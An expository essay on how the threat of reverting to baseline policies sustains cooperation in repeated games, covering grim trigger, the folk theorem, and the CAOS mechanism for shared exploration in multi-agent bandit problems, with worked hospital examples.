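# Reverting to a baseline policy as a threat that sustains cooperation between learning agents

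## How a baseline can serve as a threat

Agents that learn by trial and error can often learn faster together than apart. They can pool their data, divide up the work of trying uncertain options, or share the burden of an experiment. But each agent may do better still by benefiting from the others' efforts without contributing, which economists call free riding. If every agent reasons this way, cooperation never starts.

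Agents can deter cheating without a contract, court or payment by threatening to return to their baseline policies. An agent's baseline policy is what it does when it does not cooperate with the others, and it determines the payoff the agent gets without cooperation. The agents cooperate as long as everyone does, and switch back to their baselines once somebody cheats. After this switch, called the fallback, the cheat loses the gains that cooperation would have brought in later periods. If those gains are worth more than the gain from one round of cheating, no agent wants to cheat and the fallback never happens. Economists developed the idea in the theory of repeated games, mainly in the 1970s and 1980s, and computer scientists now use it in proofs about learning algorithms.

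Two hospitals treat the same disease and have several drugs to choose from. To find the best drug, a hospital has to give some patients the less familiar ones, which may work less well. If the hospitals share results, each can run fewer trials. But each is also tempted to prescribe whatever looks best so far and wait for the other's results. Barnea, Schlisselberg and Mansour give distributed clinical trials as one example of this tension in *Collaborating in Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents* (2026). They study it as a bandit problem, a repeated choice between options ("arms") whose average rewards an agent can learn only by trying them.

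A game, in the technical sense, consists of a set of agents, the actions open to each, and the payoff that each gets from every combination of actions. Suppose that in a given month each hospital either contributes (runs its share of the trials and sends over the results) or free rides. With invented payoffs, A's first and B's second, the game might look like this:

| | B contributes | B free rides |
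| --- | --- | --- |
| A contributes | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A free rides | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs from *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026). A does better by free riding whatever B does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if B contributes, and 1 instead of 0 if B does not. The same is true for B, so both free ride. Since neither contributes, each learns only from its own patients. This is the baseline, and it is worth 1 to each agent. It is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies (here just choices of action) from which no agent gains by changing only its own.

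But hospitals deal with each other for years. In a repeated game, the same agents play the same game every period, and a strategy specifies an action for every possible history of play. What one hospital does in June can depend on what the other did in May. This requires monitoring, which means that agents can observe one another's behaviour. For now, we assume monitoring is perfect, so each hospital sees exactly what the other did.

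To add up payoffs over time, game theorists use a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1. A payoff of 1 next period is worth δ today, the same payoff a period later is worth δ², and so on. A high δ can represent patience or a relationship that is likely to continue. In *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993) point out that a game with a fixed chance of ending after each period is equivalent to an endless game with heavier discounting. For example, two perfectly patient hospitals whose relationship has a 10% chance of ending each month have a δ of 0.9.

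### Joining and not cheating

Let c be an agent's payoff per period from cooperating, b its payoff per period from the baseline, and d its payoff in a period when it cheats while the others still cooperate. Two conditions matter here, and they are easy to confuse.

The participation condition, c ≥ b, requires an agent's payoff from cooperating to be at least as high as its baseline payoff. Otherwise, the agent has no reason to join. The no-cheating condition applies to an agent that has already joined, and requires its payoff from cooperating to be at least as high as its payoff from cheating now and facing the fallback later. This condition therefore depends on the fallback. The simplest case is grim trigger, in which all agents cooperate until one deviates, then play their baselines forever.

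An agent that always cooperates collects

c + δc + δ²c + … = c/(1 − δ).

An agent that cheats today collects d once and b in every later period:

d + δb + δ²b + … = d + δb/(1 − δ).

Only cheating today needs checking. As long as nobody has cheated, every period looks like the first, so if cheating does not pay now it does not pay later. Multiplying both totals by 1 − δ gives the no-cheating condition,

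c ≥ (1 − δ)d + δb,

and solving for δ gives the threshold

δ ≥ (d − c)/(d − b).

The same inequality can be rearranged as (d − c) ≤ (c − b) × δ/(1 − δ). The left side is the one-off gain from cheating, and the right side is the gain from cooperation, c − b, that the agent would lose in every future period, discounted to today. If an agent can gain by cheating (d > c), meeting the no-cheating condition means it also meets the participation condition. But an agent can meet the participation condition without meeting the no-cheating condition, so proving that cooperation beats acting alone is not enough to show that agents will cooperate.

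For the hospitals, the threshold for the discount factor δ is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2. Garrido-Merchán calculates that cooperating yields a total of 5.0 and cheating 5.67 at δ = 0.4, while cooperating yields 7.5 and cheating 6.5 at δ = 0.6. Participation holds in both cases, since 3 is well above 1. Garrido-Merchán warns people who train learning agents on such games that the discount factor is a setting in a configuration file, so an experimenter who finds cheating at 0.4 and cooperation at 0.6 has measured the threshold, not a property of the learning algorithm.

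Agents must be more patient for a milder punishment to sustain cooperation. An agent playing tit-for-tat cooperates at first and then copies the other agent's last move, so it punishes one act of cheating for one period. Cheating such an agent in every period gains nothing once δ reaches 1/2, as under grim trigger. Above that threshold, the other agent can still gain by cheating for a payoff of 5, cooperating for a payoff of 0 while it is punished, and repeating. This alternation is worth 5/(1 − δ²), which exceeds the 3/(1 − δ) from steady cooperation whenever δ is below 2/3. At δ = 0.6, alternating is worth 7.81, compared with 7.5 for steady cooperation. Two hospitals with that discount factor could sustain cooperation by grim trigger but not by tit-for-tat.

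### A better baseline makes a weaker threat

The baseline b appears in the threshold with a minus sign in the denominator, so raising it raises the patience that cooperation requires. Suppose both hospitals get better at learning alone while the other payoffs in the table stay put:

| Baseline b | Gain from cooperating, c − b | Lowest δ under grim trigger | Average number of periods, if δ is the chance of another one |
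| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 2.9 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 21 |

The participation condition holds in every row. At b = 2.9 both hospitals still prefer cooperating to acting alone, but they can trust each other to cooperate only if they expect a long relationship. At b = 3 the threshold reaches 1, so no discount factor is high enough. A good baseline may give an agent more bargaining power when the group divides the gains, but it is a poor deterrent because an agent that does well alone loses little when cooperation ends.

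Baker and colleagues found the same effect in a model of employment. A firm promises a worker a bonus for good work that no court could verify. If the firm breaks the promise, the worker stops believing promises but will still accept a formal contract that ties pay to a measurable proxy, such as the quantity of output. This formal contract is the firm's baseline. As the proxy gets closer to what the firm values, the formal contract becomes more profitable, and past a certain point the firm would break any promise of a bonus, however small, so the informal agreement cannot be sustained.

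The opposite happens in their model when the formal contract would lose money on its own. The firm's baseline is then to shut down, which is worth zero however good the proxy is. A somewhat better proxy therefore raises only the value of the continuing relationship, and the firm can credibly promise a larger bonus. Whether progress helps or hurts cooperation depends on whether it raises b or only c. A better method for learning from one hospital's own patients raises b and may also raise c, but the threat weakens unless c rises as much. A better method for combining two hospitals' data raises only c.

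Fixed values of b, c and d are a simplification. As learners find out which option is best, they have less to gain from one another's results and so less reason to stay. Barnea and colleagues handle this by having every agent redo the comparison in every period. Using everything the group has observed so far, the agent works out its expected reward from continuing with the group and from running a single-agent algorithm for the remaining time, and it stays only while the first is larger.

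### Why anyone would carry out the fallback

A threat deters only agents who believe it will be carried out. Nash equilibrium is too weak to rule out empty threats, because in a cooperative equilibrium no agent cheats, so the threat is never carried out. Game theorists therefore use a stricter condition, subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires the strategies to remain an equilibrium after every possible history, including those in which an agent has cheated.

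Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, proposed a punishment that passes the test, in which the agents revert to a Nash equilibrium of the one-period game. ("Supergame" is an older word for an endlessly repeated game.) Friedman's theorem, as game theorists now state it, is that if an outcome gives every agent a higher payoff than some one-period Nash equilibrium does, sufficiently patient agents can sustain that outcome in a subgame perfect equilibrium by threatening to revert to the one-period equilibrium forever.

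The proof in Ray's lecture notes *Repeated Games* (2006) considers two kinds of history. If somebody has already cheated, everyone plays the baseline from then on whatever happens, so nothing a hospital does today changes tomorrow. Its best response to a neighbour that plays the baseline today is to play the baseline too, so it doesn't need to want revenge to carry out the threat. If nobody has cheated, the no-cheating condition applies, and a high enough δ satisfies it.

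In the paper's introduction, reprinted in Daughety's (1989) collection *Cournot Oligopoly*, Friedman argued that the usual notions of "threat" make no sense in such games and offered "temptation" as the nearest analogue. The paper dealt explicitly only with Nash equilibrium, but Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, observe that Friedman's strategies also meet the stricter standard of subgame perfection.

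The threat depends on the baseline being an equilibrium. It is one in the prisoner's dilemma, but in a learning problem this has to be assumed or proved. Barnea and colleagues assume that when all agents run the single-agent algorithm and share nothing, none gains by doing otherwise. They also mention another equilibrium of the same problem, in which one agent explores and broadcasts everything it finds while the others free ride, and the broadcaster would gain nothing by stopping. Agents that mean to use a fallback therefore have to agree in advance on which equilibrium it will be. The argument also covers only one agent changing course alone. Two hospitals that have reverted to the baseline might both prefer to resume cooperating, and if they expect to do so, the threat loses its force.

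### Punishing below the baseline

The harshest punishment a group can threaten is minimax punishment, which holds an agent to the lowest payoff that the others can force on it when it responds as well as it can. In the prisoner's dilemma that payoff is 1, the same as the baseline, and Ray notes that reverting to the baseline is then enough to support anything that any credible punishment could support. The bandit problem of Barnea and colleagues looks similar. One agent's choices do not affect another's rewards, so the worst that a group can do to a member is to tell it nothing, and the member can still use the best single-agent algorithm.

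Where agents can get in each other's way, there is room for more. Ray uses an example from the economist Dilip Abreu, in which two firms each choose a low, medium or high output:

| | Low | Medium | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 10, 10 | 3, 15 | 0, 7 |
| Medium | 15, 3 | 7, 7 | −4, 5 |
| High | 7, 0 | 5, −4 | −15, −15 |

The firms want to keep output low and earn 10 each. In the one-period equilibrium, both produce medium output and earn 7 each. The minimax payoff is 0, which a firm gets when it produces little while its rival floods the market. If the fallback is medium output, the formula gives a threshold of (15 − 10)/(15 − 7) = 5/8.

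Ray then tries a harsher scheme in which, after any cheating, both firms produce high output for one period, earning −15 each, and then return to low output. If either firm shirks this punishment, they start it again. A firm can refuse to take part by producing low output and earning 0 that period, so it complies only if −15(1 − δ) + 10δ is at least 0, which means δ ≥ 3/5. A punishment tailored to the offender lowers the threshold to 4/7. For one period the offender produces medium output against the other firm's high output and earns −4, and from then on it produces low output against medium and earns 3. The other firm is willing to carry this out because it earns 5 at first and 15 per period afterwards. The total improvement, from 0.625 to about 0.571, is small. If a firm could credibly threaten to hold an offender to 0 forever, the threshold would be 1/3.

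The folk theorem shows that such punishments let patient agents sustain any feasible payoffs that give each of them more than its minimax payoff. In the classical proof, the other agents hold an offender to its minimax payoff forever. This establishes only a Nash equilibrium, which Fudenberg and Maskin explain is not enough, because the others may not want to carry out the punishment once the cheating has happened.

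Fudenberg and Maskin construct a game in which an offender under minimax punishment gets 0 per period while the punisher gets −2. To make the punisher carry out the punishment, the offender would have to threaten a longer one in return, and that threat would have to be backed by a still longer one. With discounting, this chain breaks because distant periods count for almost nothing, so a very long punishment is hardly worse than a long one. For two players, they avoid this problem in their proof by having both players minimax each other for a set number of periods and then return to cooperation. If either deviates during the punishment, the count starts over, so the players can return to cooperation only by completing it.

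With three or more players that repair can fail, so Fudenberg and Maskin use rewards instead. The other players keep the offender's payoff low for long enough to wipe out its gain, and afterwards each punisher gets slightly more than it would have had without punishing. This works only if the game allows the group to raise the punishers' payoffs without also raising the offender's. Fudenberg and Maskin give a three-player game in which all players always receive the same payoff. The minimax payoff there is 0, yet no subgame perfect equilibrium gives the players less than 1/4, however patient they are.

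This result allows so many outcomes that it predicts little. Garrido-Merchán points out that patient agents in the prisoner's dilemma above can sustain payoffs of 3 each, but also 4.3 for one and 1.01 for the other. Cheating forever remains an equilibrium too. A proof that cooperation is an equilibrium shows that agents who are already cooperating have no reason to stop, but not that they will start. This is a serious gap for agents that begin with no knowledge and learn as they go.

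### When everyone knows the last period

All of these threats depend on the agents expecting to interact again. Suppose the two hospitals know that their agreement ends in December. In December neither has anything left to lose, so both free ride. Both know this in November, so nothing they do then can affect December, and they free ride in November as well. The same reasoning applies to every earlier month. In a prisoner's dilemma with a known last period, cheating throughout is the only equilibrium, no matter how many periods there are or how patient the agents are.

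Small changes in the assumptions can overturn this conclusion. Fudenberg and Maskin remark that people seem to cooperate in long finite games anyway, and they prove that a small probability of facing an opponent who does not act on the usual payoffs is enough to restore cooperation for most of a long game. The argument also fails when the end is uncertain, because players then never know that a period is the last.

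Unravelling also requires that the one-period game have a single equilibrium. Ray gives a two-period example in which one equilibrium of the one-period game gives each player 4 and another gives each player 1. In the first period, cooperating yields 5 and cheating yields 6. The players agree to play the better equilibrium in the second period if both cooperated, and the worse one otherwise. Cooperating is then worth 5 + 4δ and cheating 6 + δ, so the players can sustain cooperation in the first period if δ is at least 1/3, even though both know when the game ends.

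The bandit mechanism of Barnea and colleagues also has a known last period, but cooperation survives there for a different reason. In each period, the agents first show one another which arm they pulled, and only those that pulled their assigned arm then receive the others' results. A hospital that skips its share of the trials gets no results that month, so it cannot obtain the tempting payoff d, a month of free riding on someone else's data. The incentive to contribute therefore doesn't depend on a promise about later months. This requires actions and rewards to be verifiable, for instance because the environment signs them, so that an agent can hide a result but not forge one. Barnea and colleagues state this assumption openly.

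### Who falls back

With two agents, expelling the offender also dissolves the partnership, but in larger groups the two punishments differ substantially. Under grim trigger everyone reverts to the baseline, and each innocent agent loses c − b per period forever, which is a large loss if the alarm was false. If the group excludes only the offender, the offender still drops to b, so its no-cheating condition is as strict as before, while the others keep most of what they had. Exclusion requires something that the group can withhold, such as trial results that members do not publish. Actively harming the offender replaces b in the threshold with a lower number, so it can deter agents who are less patient, but the group must then find members willing to do the harm.

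The main version of Barnea and colleagues' mechanism excludes an agent from the sharing group if it pulls the wrong arm or withholds a result, and the others carry on without it. Following the mechanism is a Nash equilibrium, but the researchers could not show that it is subgame perfect, because agents could gossip after a deviation. An excluded hospital might pass its results to one member and not to another. The members would then hold different information and disagree about who still gains from staying, and none of them could prove that a private message was never sent.

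In their solution, every agent starts each period by reporting whether it knows of any past deviation, and if one has come to light, all agents switch permanently to the single-agent algorithm. Since at least two agents observe any deviation, no observer gains by denying it. This makes the threat credible after every history, but it also ends cooperation for agents that did nothing wrong.

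## Proofs for shared exploration: excluding agents who stop contributing

When several agents face the same bandit problem, as the two hospitals do, what one learns about an arm is just as useful to the others. But only the agent that tries the arm risks a lower reward.

*Strategic Experimentation* (Bolton and Harris, 1999) extends the classic two-armed bandit problem to many agents who learn from one another's trials. Information is then a public good, so each agent has a reason to wait for the others to produce it. The paper also identifies an opposing "encouragement effect", in which an agent may explore more now so that the others explore sooner and it can learn from them.

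Encouragement does not cancel out free riding. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) studies a version in which the uncertain arm may pay out at random moments, and shows that agents explore too little in every equilibrium where their behaviour depends only on current beliefs about the arm. In such an equilibrium, nobody responds to past free riding as such, so agents face no threat of reversion to a baseline policy if they free ride.

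### How much a free rider saves

An agent's regret is the reward it loses while exploring, compared with always choosing the best arm. A lone agent's regret keeps growing because it must keep retrying arms that look poor in case one of them is really the best. Over T periods, any algorithm that does reasonably well in every bandit problem must try each arm a number of times that grows at least in proportion to log T. Logarithms grow slowly (the logarithm of a million is only twice that of a thousand) but without limit.

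Jung, Kannan and Lutz (2018), in *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding*, proved that if a free rider can watch one agent that explores for itself, the free rider's regret stays below a fixed number however long the problem lasts. One of their strategies divides time into blocks, each twice as long as the one before. At the start of a block, the free rider checks whether the other agent has tried every arm often enough, makes up any shortfall itself, and spends the rest of the block on the arm with the best average. The required number of trials rises by a fixed amount from block to block. If that increase is large enough, the chance of settling on a wrong arm more than halves each time while the length of the block only doubles, so the expected losses shrink from block to block and add up to a finite total.

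The free rider can use even less information by pulling whichever arm the other agent has pulled most often, without seeing any rewards. This strategy picks an inferior arm only if the other agent has spent at least half its time on inferior arms, which quickly becomes very unlikely for a competent learner. Jung and colleagues show that the strategy achieves constant regret when the other agent uses UCB, a standard algorithm. UCB pulls the arm with the highest sum of average reward and a bonus that shrinks as the agent tries that arm more.

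Withholding results may not deter free riders if they can see what the group's members do. An outsider that can see which drug a hospital in the group prescribes most can prescribe the same one, so it loses little by being excluded.

Copying can fail when agents differ. A drug's effect may depend on a hospital's mix of patients, so the best drug for one hospital may be a poor choice for another. Jung and colleagues construct such cases, in which a free rider must know both the other agents' characteristics and their rewards. If it lacks either, its regret grows with log T, as it would if it were alone.

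### Punishing by ceasing to explore

In the economists' models all results are public, so a group cannot exclude anyone from them, but it can threaten to stop producing information. Hörner, Klein and Rady (2021), in *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games*, showed that this threat can be enough to eliminate free riding.

In the model, a safe arm has a known payoff and a risky arm is either good or bad. All players see everything, so they share a belief about the chance that the risky arm is good. Their total payoff is highest if they all use the risky arm when this belief is above a cutoff and the safe arm when it is below. In a numerical example with five players, this cutoff is 0.27. A player experimenting in isolation stops using the risky arm much earlier, at 0.45, because it weighs the payoff it gives up during a trial against only its own benefit, not the benefit to the other four.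 In the symmetric equilibrium where behaviour depends only on beliefs, players stop at 0.40, and between 0.40 and 0.53 they put only part of their effort into the risky arm.

Hörner and colleagues then let strategies depend on past conduct. Normally, all players explore down to a cutoff close to the efficient one. If one of them uses the safe arm when it should be exploring, everyone enters a punishment phase and uses the safe arm unless the risky one is almost certainly good. Each period, a public lottery decides whether to return to normal, provided everyone has gone along with the punishment. Otherwise, the punishment continues. The harshest version holds a player to its baseline, which is what it could earn by experimenting alone. Hörner and colleagues describe their best equilibria as having a flavour of grim trigger.

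Whether this deters free riding depends on how information about payoffs arrives. Suppose the belief is just above the cutoff, where free riding is most tempting, and a player considers skipping one round of length Δ. Skipping gains the player an amount proportional to Δ. If payoffs fluctuate continuously around a trend (a diffusion component), beliefs are about as likely to rise as to fall during the round. If they rise, further exploration is worthwhile, but the player that skipped has forfeited its benefits. The resulting loss shrinks no faster than Δ to the power 3/4. Making rounds 10,000 times shorter divides the gain by 10,000 but the loss by at most about 1,000, so the loss exceeds the gain when rounds are short enough. In the limit as Δ goes to zero, the players achieve the efficient outcome.

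The threat is weaker when news comes only as occasional lump-sum payoffs. If a single payoff proves that the risky arm is good, all players will use it forever, regardless of what anyone did before, so they cannot punish after good news. Without good news, exploration near the cutoff is about to end anyway. Hörner and colleagues find that the group therefore cannot sustain exploration at beliefs where a lone player would stop. If a payoff is only suggestive, the threat may partly work. In another example, five players can explore down to a belief of 0.399, while a lone player would stop at 0.455 and the efficient cutoff is 0.270.

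In *Bandits in the lab*, Hoelzemann and Klein (2021) had people play a game of this type and found behaviour consistent with strategic free riding. Their subjects switched often between options rather than following simple cutoffs, and some explored as "lonely pioneers". Hörner and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment counts against their efficient equilibrium as a description of how people behave.

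Language models may not behave like strategic players either. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten copies of a small language model play a discovery game in which all agents learn when one tries an unknown option. The group's welfare tended to rise, though unevenly, as agents saw more of each other's past choices, so greater visibility did not make exploration collapse.

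### The CAOS mechanism

Barnea and colleagues assume that each agent controls its own results, so the group can withhold results from an agent that stops contributing. Most earlier mechanisms relied on a planner that recommends arms to visitors who each act only once. The planner can get them to explore because it knows more than they do. Hospitals that deal with each other every month build up their own data, so the planner may lose this advantage.

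Their mechanism is called CAOS, for Collaborating Agents with Optimistic Stopping. In it, m agents choose among K arms over a known number of periods T. The agents start with a common prior, a probability distribution over how good the arms might be. They have a group algorithm A, which assigns an arm to each member of any possible group, and a solo algorithm B, which is the baseline policy. The proof assumes that B is the best an agent can do alone.

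At the start of each period, every member estimates what it would get by staying:

value of staying = expected reward this period from the arm A assigns + expected value of its position next period.

Since next period's position has the same form, the agent works backwards from the end, where no rewards remain and the value is zero. At each earlier point, it starts with the whole current group and checks whether every member would get strictly more by staying than by switching to B. If so, the group continues; otherwise, the agent checks groups with one member fewer, then two fewer, and so on. Anyone left out gets the value of running B on everything learned so far. The search always ends because an empty group has no members who could fail this check. The "optimistic" in the name refers to starting from the largest group.

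An agent leaves when staying is worth no more than B. Leaving is permanent, and the agent neither sends nor receives data afterwards. All members do the same calculation on the same data, so they agree on who stays without negotiating.

The members who stay pull their assigned arms and then exchange messages in a fixed order:

1. Each member shows the others which arm it pulled.
2. Each member sends its reward, but only to members who pulled their assigned arms.
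3. Each member forwards every reward it has just received to those same members.

Forwarding ensures that all members finish the period with identical data, without which their next calculations might disagree.

### Two hospitals, two months

An invented example shows the effect of the order of messages. Two hospitals each treat one patient a month for two months. The standard drug cures a patient with probability 0.5. The hospitals believe there is a 0.4 chance that a new drug cures with probability 0.8 and a 0.6 chance that it cures with probability 0.2. The new drug's expected cure rate is therefore 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44, which is worse than the standard drug's. The only reason to try it in the first month is to learn which drug to use in the second.

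A hospital that is the only one to try the new drug has a 0.44 chance of a cure in the first month. After a cure, it estimates the drug's chance of working at 0.64 and uses it again. After a failure, the estimate falls to 0.29 and the hospital returns to the standard drug. Its expected number of cures in the second month is 0.44 × 0.64 + 0.56 × 0.5 = 0.56. The two-month total is 1.00, the same as if it had never tried the new drug.

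If both hospitals try the new drug and share their results, there is a 0.28 chance that both patients recover. In that case the drug's expected cure rate is 0.749, and both hospitals use it in the second month. One cure and one failure cancel out, so the standard drug remains the better choice, as it does after two failures. The second month is worth 0.28 × 0.7486 + 0.72 × 0.5 = 0.5696.

| What the hospital does | First month | Second month | Total expected cures |
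| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acts alone, standard drug throughout | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Acts alone, tries the new drug first | 0.44 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Both hospitals try the new drug and share | 0.44 | 0.5696 | 1.0096 |
| Free rides on a partner that always shares | 0.50 | 0.56 | 1.06 |
| Free rides under CAOS | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Each hospital gains only 0.0096 from cooperating, but would gain a further 0.0504 by free riding on a partner that always shares. A threat to stop cooperating in the second month could not deter free riding, because that month is the last and its results are of no use to anyone.

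Under CAOS, the free rider has to show that it used the standard drug before it sees its partner's result. The partner then sends nothing, so the free rider starts the second month knowing no more than before. It ends with 1.00 instead of 1.0096. The punishment is small, but it comes in the same month as the offence, and it is just large enough because CAOS has removed the gain from cheating.

The group dissolves in the second month. Further learning would have no later use, so staying is worth exactly as much as leaving, and each hospital uses the pooled results by itself. Cooperation does not unravel from the last month as it does in a prisoner's dilemma, because a hospital has no opportunity to cheat in its last month. It already has the results it worked for, and nothing that happens later can make that work a mistake.

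With three hospitals, the value of cooperating rises to 1.029 for each, because two cures out of three are enough to favour the new drug. Larger groups will also try the new drug when they are more pessimistic about it. A lone hospital would try it only if it believed the chance that the drug is the good version was above 0.40. The threshold falls to 0.388 for two hospitals that both try the drug and share their results, and to 0.368 for three.

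### Why no member gains by deviating

The general proof that CAOS is a Nash equilibrium assumes that all agents but one follow the mechanism and considers the first point where the remaining agent departs from it.

Barnea and colleagues first show, by working backwards, that the estimated value of staying is correct when everybody complies. After the last period, the estimate is correctly zero. If the estimate is correct for the next period, it is also correct for this one. Forwarding has given all members the same data, so they all select the same group, and that group does exactly what the estimate assumed.

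If an agent should leave the group but does something else, the others still send it nothing, because they have done the same calculation and know that it should be out. The agent is therefore alone whatever it does, and B is by assumption the best course for an agent alone.

If a member that should stay pulls a different arm, the others see this before they send their rewards, so the deviator learns only from its own pull. From then on it can do no better than B would have done. It was in the group because staying was worth more than B, so deviating leaves it worse off.

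A member might also pull the correct arm but refuse to show it. It then gets no results from the others this period and is alone afterwards. If it had shown the arm and sent its reward, it would have received the others' results and could still have left next period. Extra data never makes an agent that decides alone worse off, so the member gains nothing by hiding the arm.

A member can deviate more subtly by proving that it pulled the right arm, receiving the others' rewards, and withholding its own. The others exclude it in the next period, and it runs B on the full data. An honest member would have the same data and could choose between running B and staying, so honesty is worth at least as much. A member might instead send its reward to only some members, so that they disagree about when to stop. Forwarding prevents this because the members who receive the reward pass it on.

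The conclusion is only that no deviation yields more than compliance. Some deviations yield exactly as much. In the two-month example, a hospital that tries the new drug, receives its partner's result and hides its own still ends with 1.0096, so it has no incentive either to share its result or to hide it.

### After a deviation

The formal algorithm in the appendix to Barnea and colleagues' paper is harsher than simple exclusion, since any member that has seen a deviation plays B from then on. The subgame perfect version is harsher still, because it opens with a round of reports in which a single report makes everyone play B permanently.

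The proof for this version has to show that agents will neither raise false alarms nor cover up deviations. A false alarm sends every agent to B, including the one that raised it, and B is never worth more than continuing with the mechanism. A cover-up fails if another agent also knows about the deviation and reports it.

Barnea and colleagues therefore check each possible first deviation and find that at least one other agent would notice it. All members notice a wrong arm or a missing arm report. If a member fails to send another its reward, the intended recipient notices. If an agent outside the group sends data to anyone, or a member sends data to an outsider, the recipient knows the message should not have been sent. An agent that has left and then fails to play B may go unnoticed, but this affects nobody else, and Barnea and colleagues do not count it as a deviation.

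The argument is weaker than it might seem because the offender counts as one of the witnesses. Suppose an excluded hospital secretly passes its data to one member, and only these two know. Each reports the message because it expects the other to report it, in which case denying it would achieve nothing. But if both kept quiet, the group would carry on, and the member would have the group's data plus the data it received from the excluded hospital. The proof covers only one agent changing its strategy, so it does not rule out two agents keeping quiet together. A real group also probably wouldn't give up a profitable arrangement over one stray message.

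### What happens when the burden is unequal

Cooperation in equilibrium is useful only if the agents learn well. Barnea and colleagues prove their strongest result for a symmetric A, which assigns the same arm to all members in each period. In that case, no agent's expected regret under CAOS is higher than it would be if everyone obeyed A. Symmetric members face identical choices, so they stay or leave together, and they leave only when B is at least as good.

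If A is a group version of UCB, each agent's regret is at most proportional to

the sum over inferior arms of log T / (mΔ), plus K,

where Δ is the amount by which an arm falls short of the best one, and the whole expression is an average over the prior. The first part shrinks in proportion to the size of the group, so ten hospitals would each bear about a tenth of it. The K does not shrink. All members pull the same arm at the same time, so each of them has to try every arm at least once, even if one trial would have been enough for the whole group.

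A group can avoid this duplication by giving its members different arms, but then some do more of the exploring than others. In the two-month example, suppose one hospital tries the new drug while the other uses the standard one, and both see the result. Their payoffs are 1.00 and 1.06, for a total of 2.06, compared with 2.0192 if both try the new drug. The pair does better, but the hospital that explores gets no more than it would alone, so under the CAOS rule it leaves. Drawing lots doesn't help, because although each hospital expects 1.03 before the draw, the loser has nothing to gain by staying after it.

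Barnea and colleagues give an extreme example. An agent acting alone has regret R. With n agents, A picks one at random as the "victim", who has regret 2R, while the others have 2R/(n − 1) each. The average regret is 4R/n, which for 100 agents is 0.04R, excellent by the usual standard. But once the victim knows its role, it prefers to leave and have regret R. A then picks a new victim from the remaining 99, who also leaves. This continues until the group has dissolved, before anyone has pulled an arm, and all 100 agents end up with regret R.

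Each agent in this example meets the participation condition before the draw, but the group still fails because CAOS lets members reconsider after they learn their roles. Average regret is therefore the wrong standard for judging whether an algorithm will hold a group together. Barnea and colleagues use a stricter standard, which calculates regret as if every agent, in every period, received the worst expected reward that A gives to any member. They prove that no agent's regret under CAOS exceeds the regret calculated this way. This guarantee is nearly worthless for the victim algorithm, which is appropriate because the group fails under that algorithm.

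The result is useful for less lopsided algorithms. In successive elimination, the group divides the remaining arms among its members and drops an arm once the data show with high confidence that another is better. Every agent's regret under CAOS is then at most proportional to K log T / (mΔ), where Δ is now the gap between the best arm and the runner-up, again averaged over the prior. The bound has no separate K term, so an agent's regret can be smaller than the number of arms if the group is large enough. Even a crude scheme that assigns each agent one arm for the whole exploration phase works tolerably well. Its regret bound grows with T to the power 2/3, much faster than log T, but still falls as the group grows.

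These are upper bounds, and Barnea and colleagues say that the ones for asymmetric algorithms may not be tight. A group could also choose A based on how it divides the burden. *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (2021) applies John Nash's theory of bargaining to this problem. In that theory, four fairness conditions single out one solution. An even division also has a practical advantage in a group that members can leave, because nobody has to be the victim.

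### How much rests on the assumptions

CAOS depends heavily on verifiable rewards. If a hospital in the two-month example could forge a record, it would use the standard drug, submit a made-up trial of the new one, receive its partner's genuine result, and collect 1.06. If the forged record shows a failure, the partner never adopts the new drug, even if its own trial produced a cure, and ends with 0.94, less than it would have had alone. Barnea and colleagues list relaxing the assumption of verifiable rewards as an open problem.

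However, exploration can continue when results are private. Renault, Solan and Vieille (2026), in *Strategic experimentation with privately observed payoffs*, study two players who take turns, see each other's choices but not the results, and cannot send messages. A single success proves that the risky arm is good. If results were public, the players would give up after as many failures as a lone player, which is generally too early for the pair. When results are private, they make at least as many attempts, because a player who keeps going might have had a success, which encourages the other to continue. In the pure-strategy equilibria that Renault and colleagues consider reasonable, the players fall at most two short of the socially best number of experiments and never exceed twice that number.

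In *Multiplayer Bandit Learning, from Competition to Cooperation* (Brânzei and Peres, 2019), players also see each other's choices but not each other's rewards. In a range of cases, players who care only about their own rewards earn strictly more than they would alone. This is encouraging for learning without a mechanism, but it weakens the threat of the fallback. An excluded agent that can still watch the others has a better baseline than B, and a much better one in the copying result of Jung and colleagues. CAOS therefore needs a group that can hide both its choices and its results from outsiders.

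The common prior matters because agents have to agree on when to stop. In the two-month example, a hospital that puts the chance of the good version at 0.40 values cooperation at 1.0096 and keeps cooperating. A hospital that puts it at 0.38 values cooperation at 0.994 and uses the standard drug. Its partner assumes that they share a prior, so it cannot distinguish this honest disagreement from free riding and starts the fallback.

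Sharing must also place no burden on the sender. If sending a result takes even a little staff time, a hospital in the example does better by trying the new drug, receiving its partner's result and withholding its own. It loses nothing by this, since the group is about to dissolve. Both hospitals reason the same way, so neither sends anything and each is back to 1.00. A longer horizon doesn't solve the problem. Nobody sends results in the second-to-last period, so a member has nothing to lose by withholding them in the period before that, and so on back to the start. CAOS avoids this unravelling only if complying with the last useful exchange places no burden on the sender. A trusted third party that released the results only after receiving all of them would solve the problem, but CAOS doesn't use one.

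Agents have more to lose from exploring if they are rivals, because their results then help a competitor. In the extreme case that Brânzei and Peres study, where one player's gain is the other's loss, both explore less than a single player would.

Finally, the agents have to compute the value of staying. With 20 members there are over a million possible groups to check, and the agents have to check them for every history that might follow. Barnea and colleagues offer a simpler version that considers only the full group and the empty one, so cooperation ends for all as soon as one member would rather leave. This version has the same regret guarantees and removes the search through possible groups, but agents still have to work backwards through all possible futures, and they need an optimal B to compare with. In practice they would probably approximate both. The two hospitals gain less than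 1% from cooperating, so a 1% error in either value could make them leave a group they should have stayed in.

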